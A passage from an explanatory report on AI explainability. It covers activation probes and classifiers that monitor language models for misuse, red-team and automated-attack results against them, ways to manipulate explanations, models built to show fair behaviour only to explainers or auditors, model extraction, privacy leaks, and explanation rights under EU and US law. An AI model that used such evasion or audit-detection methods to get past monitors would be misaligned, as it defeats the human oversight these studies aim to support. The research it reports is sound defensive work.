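| Requests disguised by another AI model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Overall, the language model was slightly more accurate by the team's own measure, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

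A more recent probe did better against text monitors. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained one for Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection AI. They used more than a million labelled passages from long sessions in which the model could use software tools. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general language model that received the company's policy and judged each passage once:

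| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's main advantage was in locating the harmful part of a conversation, which matters if the developer wants to interrupt the model at that moment. It still did better than Kimi K3 on passages when Alfano and colleagues compared them at equal false alarm rates, so its lead did not come only from flagging more passages. But the probe had been trained on labels produced in the same way as the test's labels, while Kimi K3 had no special training. On single requests outside such sessions, the text classifiers did better when false alarms had to be rare.

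The last row of the table could matter most in practice, although Kimi K3 judged whole coding sessions while the probe monitored them continuously. At these rates, if 100 of a million coding sessions were malicious, the probe would interrupt about 5,600 harmless sessions and the text monitor about 300. The probe also reduced the model's output by 4.8% at 64 simultaneous users when it shared a graphics processor with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own.

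One way to reduce false alarms is to use a probe only to select conversations for closer checking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, designed to guard against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, during which it blocked no one, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a text classifier on everything. Combining the scores also helps because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. Google's team found a similar benefit when its probe referred 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margin of error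 was wide.

Testers have also tried to beat Anthropic's system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness, and no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call this their most robust system so far. The evidence for that ranking is thin, because at the previous system's rate the testers would have found only one or two weaknesses in the same number of attempts. The test does support the claim that the new system is about as hard to beat as the previous one, at roughly an eighth of the cost.

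The probe for Beam has not been tested this way. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had developed against Beam without the probe. If flagged attacks count as blocked, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still succeeded for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not learn which requests the probe would miss.

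## Can explanations themselves be attacked or misused?

An attacker can change a model's explanation without changing its prediction. Moving the highlighted area on a scan, for example, might lead a doctor to take a biopsy from the wrong place. A model's owner may also want to mislead people about how it works. Even an honest explanation gives outsiders information about the model, and sometimes about the people whose records were used to train it.

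### The same prediction with a different explanation

A function that returns the larger of two inputs outputs 0.51 at (0.51, 0.50), with a gradient of 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. Changing each input by 0.01 to get (0.50, 0.51) leaves the output the same but swaps the gradients. A neural network contains many switches like this, so an attacker can search for a small input change that flips enough of them to alter a saliency map without changing the label.

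Small changes to an image can alter the map that highlights which pixels mattered most to a network's prediction, without altering the prediction itself. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed this with 512 photographs that a network had labelled correctly. They changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a picture of a truck, they moved the highlight to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were harder to manipulate than the other two methods they tested, but still vulnerable. Even random changes of the same size replaced, on average, more than 70% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important, although the overall shape of the maps mostly survived.

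Example-based explanations were vulnerable too. When the researchers slightly altered 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five.

As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the saliency methods had not failed, because each map correctly described how sensitive the network was at that exact picture. A faithful explanation can therefore still be easy to manipulate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the mathematical remedy, which is to limit how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. SmoothGrad approximates this by averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. In the two-input example, with noise of about 0.1, the gradients average roughly 0.53 and 0.47 before the change and 0.47 and 0.53 after it. However, the average no longer describes the model at the exact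 input.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a provable guarantee, but only for classifiers that vote over many random subsets of the input's features. In a test on film reviews that an attacker had altered, deleting the 10% of words it ranked highest changed the label 98% of the time, so it had found words that mattered.

### A discriminatory model that looks fair

A model's owner can do more than alter inputs, because the owner can design the model around the explanation method. LIME and SHAP, the software that Lundberg and Lee introduced to estimate Shapley values, both query the model with altered versions of a person's record. LIME adds random noise to the values, and SHAP replaces some of them with values from reference data. The result may be a record that no real person would have, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A dishonest owner can therefore build a model e that behaves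 differently on such records:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f discriminates and ψ does not. Real people get their decisions from f, but the explanation mostly describes ψ.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such models with data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In each case, f relied on a single sensitive feature and ψ on a harmless one. The table shows how often the explanation of a new record no longer gave the sensitive feature as the main reason:

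| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (COMPAS) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP at all. Models designed to fool SHAP disagreed with the original discriminatory model on 9% to 25% of new records, so they did not fully preserve its discrimination.

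Slack and colleagues built the biased models themselves, so their study shows that the trick is possible, not that any lender has used it. The trick would also work poorly against anyone with access to the real decisions. The model that evaded detection by LIME classified defendants purely by race, so a simple comparison of outcomes by race would have revealed the bias immediately.

A newer attribution method did much better on models of this kind. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that, with a model built to fool SHAP, the new method ranked race first for 90.5% of records, while SHAP did so for 4%. With a model built to fool LIME, the figures were 89.5% and 0%. But an owner who expected the new method to be used would build a model to fool it instead. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that any explanation method meeting certain natural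 conditions will fail to distinguish some unfair models from fair ones. The survey treats this as a limit on what a method can guarantee and does not conclude that audits should abandon explanations.

### Copying a model through its explanations

One explanation can reveal the whole formula of the two-sensor alarm. When both sensors read 1, the gradient gives the two weights, 1 and 1. The output is also 1, so the constant must be −1. Anyone who knows that the alarm is a single neuron can build an exact copy.

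Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer. Copying a network with d inputs and h hidden neurons from its outputs alone takes at least on the order of d × h queries. With gradients, and under certain conditions on the weights, it takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs.

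Researchers also trained copies of real image classifiers to match the originals' outputs and gradients. With gradients, a copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries, compared with 1,000 with outputs alone. For two larger networks that classify colour photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad explanations were as useful for copying as raw gradients, so a defence against altered inputs may do nothing to prevent copying.

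Counterfactuals help an attacker copy a model by showing where its decision changes. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, a copy made with counterfactuals agreed with an income classifier about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. A company might not notice so few queries, especially if the attacker spread them over several accounts. Query limits are more useful when copying a model takes many queries. One attack needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to produce an image classifier with 81% accuracy, and a comparable attack without gradients needed 20 million.

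### What explanations reveal about people

If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease. A network is often more certain about records it was trained on, so small changes to those records hardly affect its output, which means the gradients are small. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used these gradients to guess which records had been in the training data.

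The attack worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, but not on two image collections, census data or diabetes patients' records. The Texas model had largely memorised its training data, and was right for 98% of those records but only 52% of new ones. The census model was right for 85% of both. Combining explanations with predictions revealed no more than the better of the two alone, so a company that already publishes detailed predictions may add little risk by explaining them.

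Example-based explanations were much worse for privacy because they display training records. The researchers trained a model on data from 2,000 diabetes patients and requested explanations for those same patients. With five examples per explanation, 63% of the patients' own records appeared, including those of all the children under 10, though there were only a few of them. Small groups were often more exposed than average, but Black people in the census data were less exposed.

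Shokri and colleagues did no better than chance when they used LIME or SmoothGrad explanations to tell whether an example was in a model's training data. A later attack described by Oksuz and colleagues succeeded with both methods. It altered the parts of a picture that the explanation ranked as most or least important, then measured how the model's confidence changed. The attack ranked a random training picture above a random new one more than 91% of the time. But a version that chose the parts without explanations also beat older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the attack's success.

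An explanation can reveal the record it explains. For a linear model, a feature's Shapley share is its weight times its difference from the average. Suppose a lender's model gives 2 points per £1,000 of income, and the average income is £40,000. If an applicant's income has a share of −20 points, the applicant earns £30,000. The review describes an attack that estimated customers' data from Shapley explanations on services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM.

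A defence therefore has to match the attack. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record affects the model much, which protects people in the training data. It does not protect an applicant whose explanation someone intercepts, so companies should store and share explanations as carefully as the data behind them. According to the review, *DeepLeak* (2026) tested 15 explanation methods and reduced leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95% by clipping, masking or adding noise to the explanations, which made them at most 3.3% less useful on average. But even a company that publishes no explanations may be vulnerable, because an attacker can sometimes train a substitute model on the original's predictions and explain the substitute.

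### When the explainer benefits from the choice

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company can mislead people without any of these tricks. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, but a lender who has refused an applicant may prefer one that is hard to challenge, and can usually choose from many defensible explanations.

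Suppose a lender's score is twice the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, plus five times the number of years in their current job. The lender approves scores of 100 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in the job for two years scores 70 and is refused. The Shapley shares depend on which baseline the lender uses:

| Baseline | Income share | Job share |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant: £40,000, 3 years | 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 | 5 × (2 − 3) = −5 |
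| Average approved applicant: £42,000, 9 years | 2 × (30 − 42) = −24 | 5 × (2 − 9) = −35 |

Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan. The main reason is low income if the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but too little time in the job if the comparison is with the average approved applicant. Both calculations are correct, so the lender can choose which reason to give. If the job rule disadvantaged people who had taken time off to raise children, the lender could avoid drawing attention to it by using the average applicant as the baseline. Counterfactual explanations offer a similar choice, since either £15,000 more income or six more years in the job would have been enough for approval.

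Real models leave even more room for choice. In a credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The lender also chooses the model, and for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one credit model also worked for another that was almost as accurate.

These results show that a lender can mislead applicants, but they don't measure how often lenders do. They are still a serious objection to letting the lender choose the explanation, because the applicant sees only one and cannot tell what the others would have shown.

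### Would rules or audits solve the problem?

If a regulator prescribed the explanation method, its settings and the baseline, only one set of shares would be possible in the loan example. But the lender could still choose between similarly accurate models, and knowing the method in advance would make it easier to build a model for which that method gives misleading explanations. Regulators could make this harder by checking models with several methods and not announcing which ones.

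Another answer is to let an independent auditor query the model. Bordt and colleagues think the auditor should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. That would expose models like those of Slack and colleagues if the auditor used realistic records. If the records were artificial, the model might detect them and produce fair decisions only for the test.

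*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that checking whether explanations are consistent with a model's decisions can take an enormous number of queries, especially when there are many features and each explanation covers only a small region. Suppose applicants have 20 yes-or-no features, which makes about a million possible combinations, and each explanation covers only people who differ from the recipient in at most one feature. If 1,000 random applicants pooled their explanations, only about 2% of them would have an explanation that covered anyone else in the group.

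Even so, explanations can help an auditor who can already query the model, at least when the model is simple. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) found counterfactuals extremely helpful for auditing linear classifiers. The nearest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has no effect on the decision. The auditor can easily check that a counterfactual changes the decision, but checking that it is the nearest one takes more work.

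Companies could also disclose the model, its code and its training data only to a regulator. This would reduce the risk of copying and privacy leaks, and let the regulator compute its own explanations. Bordt and colleagues agree that full access would allow powerful tests, but they warn that examining a large system takes considerable staff and money, and that no test can identify a single correct explanation. The refused applicant would still have nothing to challenge the decision with, and would depend on the regulator to notice the problem and act.

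## What does the law require to be explained?

Laws in the European Union and the United States let people, such as refused loan applicants, ask an organisation directly for the reasons behind its decision. Some require the organisation to give reasons even if nobody asks. Most of these laws apply whether the software is a neural network or a short formula. The best-known court cases concern credit scores, which applicants could not understand mainly because the companies kept the calculation secret.

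### The text of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of an online credit application is a typical example. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

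Three other articles require a company that makes decisions of this kind to disclose that it does so and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as their significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person concerned, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but none of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recitals, which introduce the rules and set out their purpose, help courts interpret the articles but are not binding in themselves.

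### Was there a right to an explanation at all?

Before the GDPR came into force, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that it would in effect create a right to an explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, which would be difficult for neural networks.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. They thought the GDPR required a company to explain how its system works in general, which it can do before deciding anything, but not why the system reached a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it should have the same meaning. Legislators had also considered making a right to an explanation binding, but left it in the recital.

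Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed with both sides. They argued that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations are as different as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi supposed. For example, the loan score in the previous section gave points for income and years in the job, and an applicant who knows the formula and the pass mark can work out exactly why the lender refused. Nobody could do the same with a general description of a large neural network, so the disagreement mattered most for the models that are hardest to explain.

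Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi gave the more convincing account of how the GDPR was drafted, but the EU's highest court has since adopted an interpretation much closer to that of Selbst and Powles.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. SCHUFA matches each person's data with groups of people who had similar data in the past, and estimates the probability that the person will pay. Banks, phone companies and landlords use the result.

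After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret and pointed out that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it.

On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the bank "draws strongly" on that score when deciding about the contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would leave a gap, because the bureau would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank would owe an explanation it could not give. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the bureau, which knows how the score works.

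It also meant that applicants now had to show that the bank had relied heavily on the score, though they had no access to the bank's internal files.

### What the company has to explain

On 27 February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software had rated her credit as inadequate. The court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated procedure works and of the result it produced for them. They need this information to exercise their right to contest the decision.

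The company has to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A bank that simply handed over all of its network's weights would therefore fail to comply.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had recommended such counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant that an extra £15,000 of income would have led to approval. The court did not prescribe this format, so companies can choose others, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

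Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law did by generally denying access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

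That seems a sensible compromise. Companies have some reason to worry, since explanations can help a competitor copy a model. But one applicant's counterfactual reveals very little about a large model, and a judge can allow its disclosure while keeping the full formula confidential.

### The German judgments of October 2026

For years, German credit bureaus could rely on a 2014 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. According to Blasek (2025), the ruling meant that, under the data protection law of the time, trade secrecy covered the score formula, the weighting of its elements and the choice of comparison groups. A bureau could disclose that it used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, without revealing how much each element counted.

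On 21 October 2026, the same court decided four cases against SCHUFA under the GDPR. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), SCHUFA had already given the claimants their stored data and tables of the scores it had sent to companies over the previous twelve months. The tables included the estimated probability of payment and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of the person's credit history. The claimants had also asked how SCHUFA calculated their scores from this data, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell them more.

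SCHUFA, the German credit agency, won all four appeals. The Federal Court set aside the orders against it and sent the cases back to the court in Dresden, because a person has a right to an explanation of a score only if the score was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a refused contract.

The reasons for the judgments are less favourable to SCHUFA than the outcome. The claimant has to prove that the score was decisive, but *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the court made this fairly easy. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company turned the person down soon afterwards, courts should presume that the score was the reason. If a phone company refused someone the day after receiving their score, that person would therefore not need the company's internal files to prove their case. SCHUFA could still try to show that the refusal had another cause, such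 as a failed identity check.

Where the right exists, the letters that SCHUFA sent in 2023 do not satisfy it. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the written judgments, SCHUFA would have to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against one another. SCHUFA cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The judges also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

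The court in Dresden still has to examine each score separately and decide how much detail SCHUFA must provide, and the claimants have to reword two requests that were too vague. The Federal Court also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. No company receives that score, so it can hardly have determined whether a consumer got a contract.

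In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can examine the method only after it has harmed them. In her view, the court has turned a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The practical objection is a good one, because someone about to look for a flat would rather understand a poor score before a landlord sees it. The court's position is legally defensible, since Article 15 ties information about the logic to automated decisions. But the article requires this information "at least" in those cases, which leaves room for a broader reading.

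The judgments may help consumers more than some critics had expected. Three weeks earlier, Janal (2026) had accused German civil courts in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* of mostly keeping their old position on credit scores and finding new arguments for it.

SCHUFA has meanwhile introduced a new score based on twelve published criteria, although vzbv has collected complaints about its transparency. A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), a trade association for digital companies, had criticised the draft for banning any use of address data in scores. The four judgments concern the old score, but their interpretation of the GDPR will also matter for other companies that sell automated assessments of people.

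### A fine for deciding without people

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for unlawfully using automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published by the European Data Protection Board in October 2026, describes the case. Uber's software deactivated accounts temporarily when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The drivers then lost their income from Uber. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

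The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions and had not given drivers all the information about them that Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has made a final ruling.

Uber was fined for letting software make decisions alone and for telling drivers too little about it. It could have avoided much of the problem by having people genuinely review each case, which requires staff but no interpretability research. The size of the fine therefore does not show that regulators now expect companies to explain the inner workings of their neural networks.

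In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that its employees, not its software, had decided to deactivate several drivers. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

A separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, deals with such cases more directly. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. These duties apply even if software only supported the decision.

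### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's right applies only to fully automated decisions. If a bank employee considers both a score and the applicant's circumstances before refusing a loan, Article 22 may not apply, even if the score heavily influenced the employee. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission says such rules are needed because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly.

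The strictest rules apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, hiring, education and access to public benefits. The second is AI in products that already have to meet safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks, how it performs for particular groups of people and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain its output. A developer could therefore argue that a system without such features complies if good instructions and test results are enough for organisations to use it properly.

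Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They should also remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness alone may not help much, since the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did little to help clinicians resist biased models.

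Of these articles, only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

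Article 86 covers cases where a bank employee makes the final decision with the help of a score, but it may require less detail than the GDPR does. A bank could perhaps comply by telling the applicant that the score was the most important factor and that the main reasons were low income and existing debts. The applicant would not necessarily learn how the model had produced the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will remain the main basis for challenging fully automated decisions.

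Article 86 does not help most of the people in this report's medical and driving cases. Software that reads scans is normally high-risk because it is part of a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so a patient whose bleed it missed would have no right under this article. Annex III does list systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, but not self-driving cars, so a pedestrian injured by one would have to rely on accident investigators or the evidence rules in product liability law.

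### When the AI Act's rules start

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products. But the European bodies responsible for technical standards missed their deadlines, and in May 2026 legislators adopted amendments that postponed the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Articles 13 and 14 are among the postponed rules.

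It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The article is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies rather than the one on high-risk systems, and the Parliament's timeline lists no separate date for it. On a literal reading, it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. An applicant could therefore argue that the bank already owes an explanation, because Annex III exists and lists credit-scoring systems. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027. The bank's reading seems more natural, because legislators postponed those rules to give companies time to prepare, and a company would struggle to explain a system whose developer does not yet have to document it.

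Even then, the Act will generally apply to systems already in use only after a significant change to their design, although public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A bank that keeps its old credit model unchanged could therefore avoid these duties for some time, but the GDPR would still apply.

### New rights in consumer credit and planned changes to Article 22

The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026, gives credit applicants a more direct route to an explanation. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. If a lender's credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also express a view and have a person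 review both the assessment and any refusal.

The word "involves" makes this right much broader than the one in the GDPR. The applicant does not have to show that software made the decision alone or that the score was decisive. The lender must give the explanation, so a lender that buys scores will need enough information from the bureau to explain them. A lender that refuses an application must also tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

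In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. Companies can currently use automated decisions if they are "necessary" for a contract, but lawyers disagree about whether automation can be necessary when a person could have made the decision. The proposal would settle this in the companies' favour. It would also let companies more easily refuse requests for personal data that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which could affect applicants who want an explanation to prepare a lawsuit. The AI Act amendments of May 2026 are separate from this proposal and did not change Article 22.

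Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already relaxed its version. A 2025 law permits most automated decisions as long as people receive information about them and can make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

### Software that French authorities may not use

French law comes closer than the GDPR to limiting which models an organisation may use. Under a 2016 act, anyone subject to an administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask the public authority how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from. The authority must also disclose the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting as applied to that person's situation. The right also covers decisions that the software only supported, but it has exceptions for matters such as national security.

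In 2018, France's Constitutional Council added a requirement that authorities leaving decisions entirely to software must understand the system well enough to explain, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled each person's case. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This would exclude a network that keeps learning in use without such oversight. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules, but the authority would still have to be able to explain the network's decisions in detail.

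### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The lender must either include the principal reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just refer to its internal policy or tell the applicant that their credit score was too low.

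This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The rules contain no exception for complicated models. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was then responsible for them, stated that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving accurate reasons. On paper, at least, this is a stronger incentive to use interpretable models than anything in the AI Act.

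But the reasons can be very brief. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them. The lender can write "length of residence" without saying how long would have been acceptable, so an applicant may know what to ask about next but still not know what to change.

The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. They can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. As in the loan example, changing the comparison group can change the main reason. A lender with only two factors would probably give both, but if there were thirty, its choice of method could determine which four the applicant sees. American law therefore explicitly permits some of the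 freedom that Bordt and colleagues warn about, although any other method a lender uses must give results similar to one of these two.

Some states have added rights that go beyond credit. Since July 2025, people in Minnesota have been able to question the result of automated profiling that significantly affects them. They can ask for the reason and, if feasible, what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future. If the company used inaccurate data, they can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. California's rules cover businesses that use software to replace human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring, and these businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask how the software processed their information and how the business used the output. Both states exempt much of the data that federal financial privacy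 law already covers, so a refused loan applicant will usually have to rely on the federal rules.

The main rights look like this:

| Who may ask | About what | From whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the EU subject to a significant, fully automated decision (GDPR) | The logic of the procedure and how it led to the result | Whoever made the decision, including a credit bureau whose score was decisive | May 2018 |
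| Applicants for consumer credit in the EU | The credit assessment and the effect of automated processing on it | The lender | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| Platform workers in the EU | Decisions that software made or supported | The platform | 2 December 2026, through national law |
| People harmed by a decision based on a system in Annex III (AI Act, Article 86) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The organisation that used the system | 2 December 2027, or arguably 2 August 2026 |
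| Organisations that use high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 13) | How to interpret the output, and the system's accuracy and limits | The developer | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| People subject to algorithmic decisions by French authorities | The data, parameters and weighting applied to their case | The authority | 2017 |
| Refused credit applicants in the United States | The principal reasons | The lender | 1977 |
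| People in Minnesota whom automated profiling significantly affects | The reason, and what could have changed the decision | The company responsible | July 2025 |
| People in California subject to significant automated decisions | How the software processed their information, and how the business used the output | The business | 1 January 2027 |

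## Can today's explanations support a challenge to a decision?

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her it would have approved it if she earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. If she really earns £30,000, this explanation gives her recourse, which takes the decision as correct and concerns what she can change, such as finding a better-paid job before applying again. If she earns £48,000 and the bank has the wrong figure, she can use the same explanation to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed, which is called contestability.

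Her challenge is harder if the bank has the right figures but its model makes a wrong prediction from them. She then has to show that someone with her income, debts and job would probably repay, and it is much less clear that an explanation helps with that.

### The case for counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactual explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change, without anyone having to look inside the model. A company only has to find a change to the input that produces a different output, so it does not have to explain to customers how a neural network works.

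In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactual explanations can help people contest decisions based on wrong data. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but they read it as not requiring a company to say which data influenced a decision. A person might then have to check tens of thousands of entries for errors. If the counterfactual mentions income, she knows to check her income first.

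For recourse, they suggested that a lender could promise by contract to approve the loan if the applicant met the stated condition within a set time. Without that promise, she might raise her income to £45,000 and find that the lender had changed its model.

How much an explanation helps also depends on who reconsiders the decision, which the GDPR leaves unclear. If a person ignores the software and decides afresh, the software's reasons hardly matter. A person might instead weigh the software's assessment against the applicant's objections, or check the data and let the software decide again. The software might also decide again without human involvement. Wachter and colleagues noticed that if a person makes the new decision, it is no longer fully automated, so the applicant loses the right under the GDPR to contest it.

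### What makes a refusal wrong?

Researchers often say that explanations help people contest decisions but don't say when a challenge should succeed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to fill that gap by judging a lender's decision by the lender's own standards. They choose those standards because most disputes end in negotiation, and a lender should give way if its own principles require it.

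Let x be the applicant's true features, such as income and debts, and let τ be the probability of repayment above which the lender wants to approve a loan. They distinguish three decisions:

| Decision | The lender approves if | Why it may differ from the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | The applicant will in fact repay | |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true share of people with features x who repay | Some people with good prospects default, and some with poor prospects repay |
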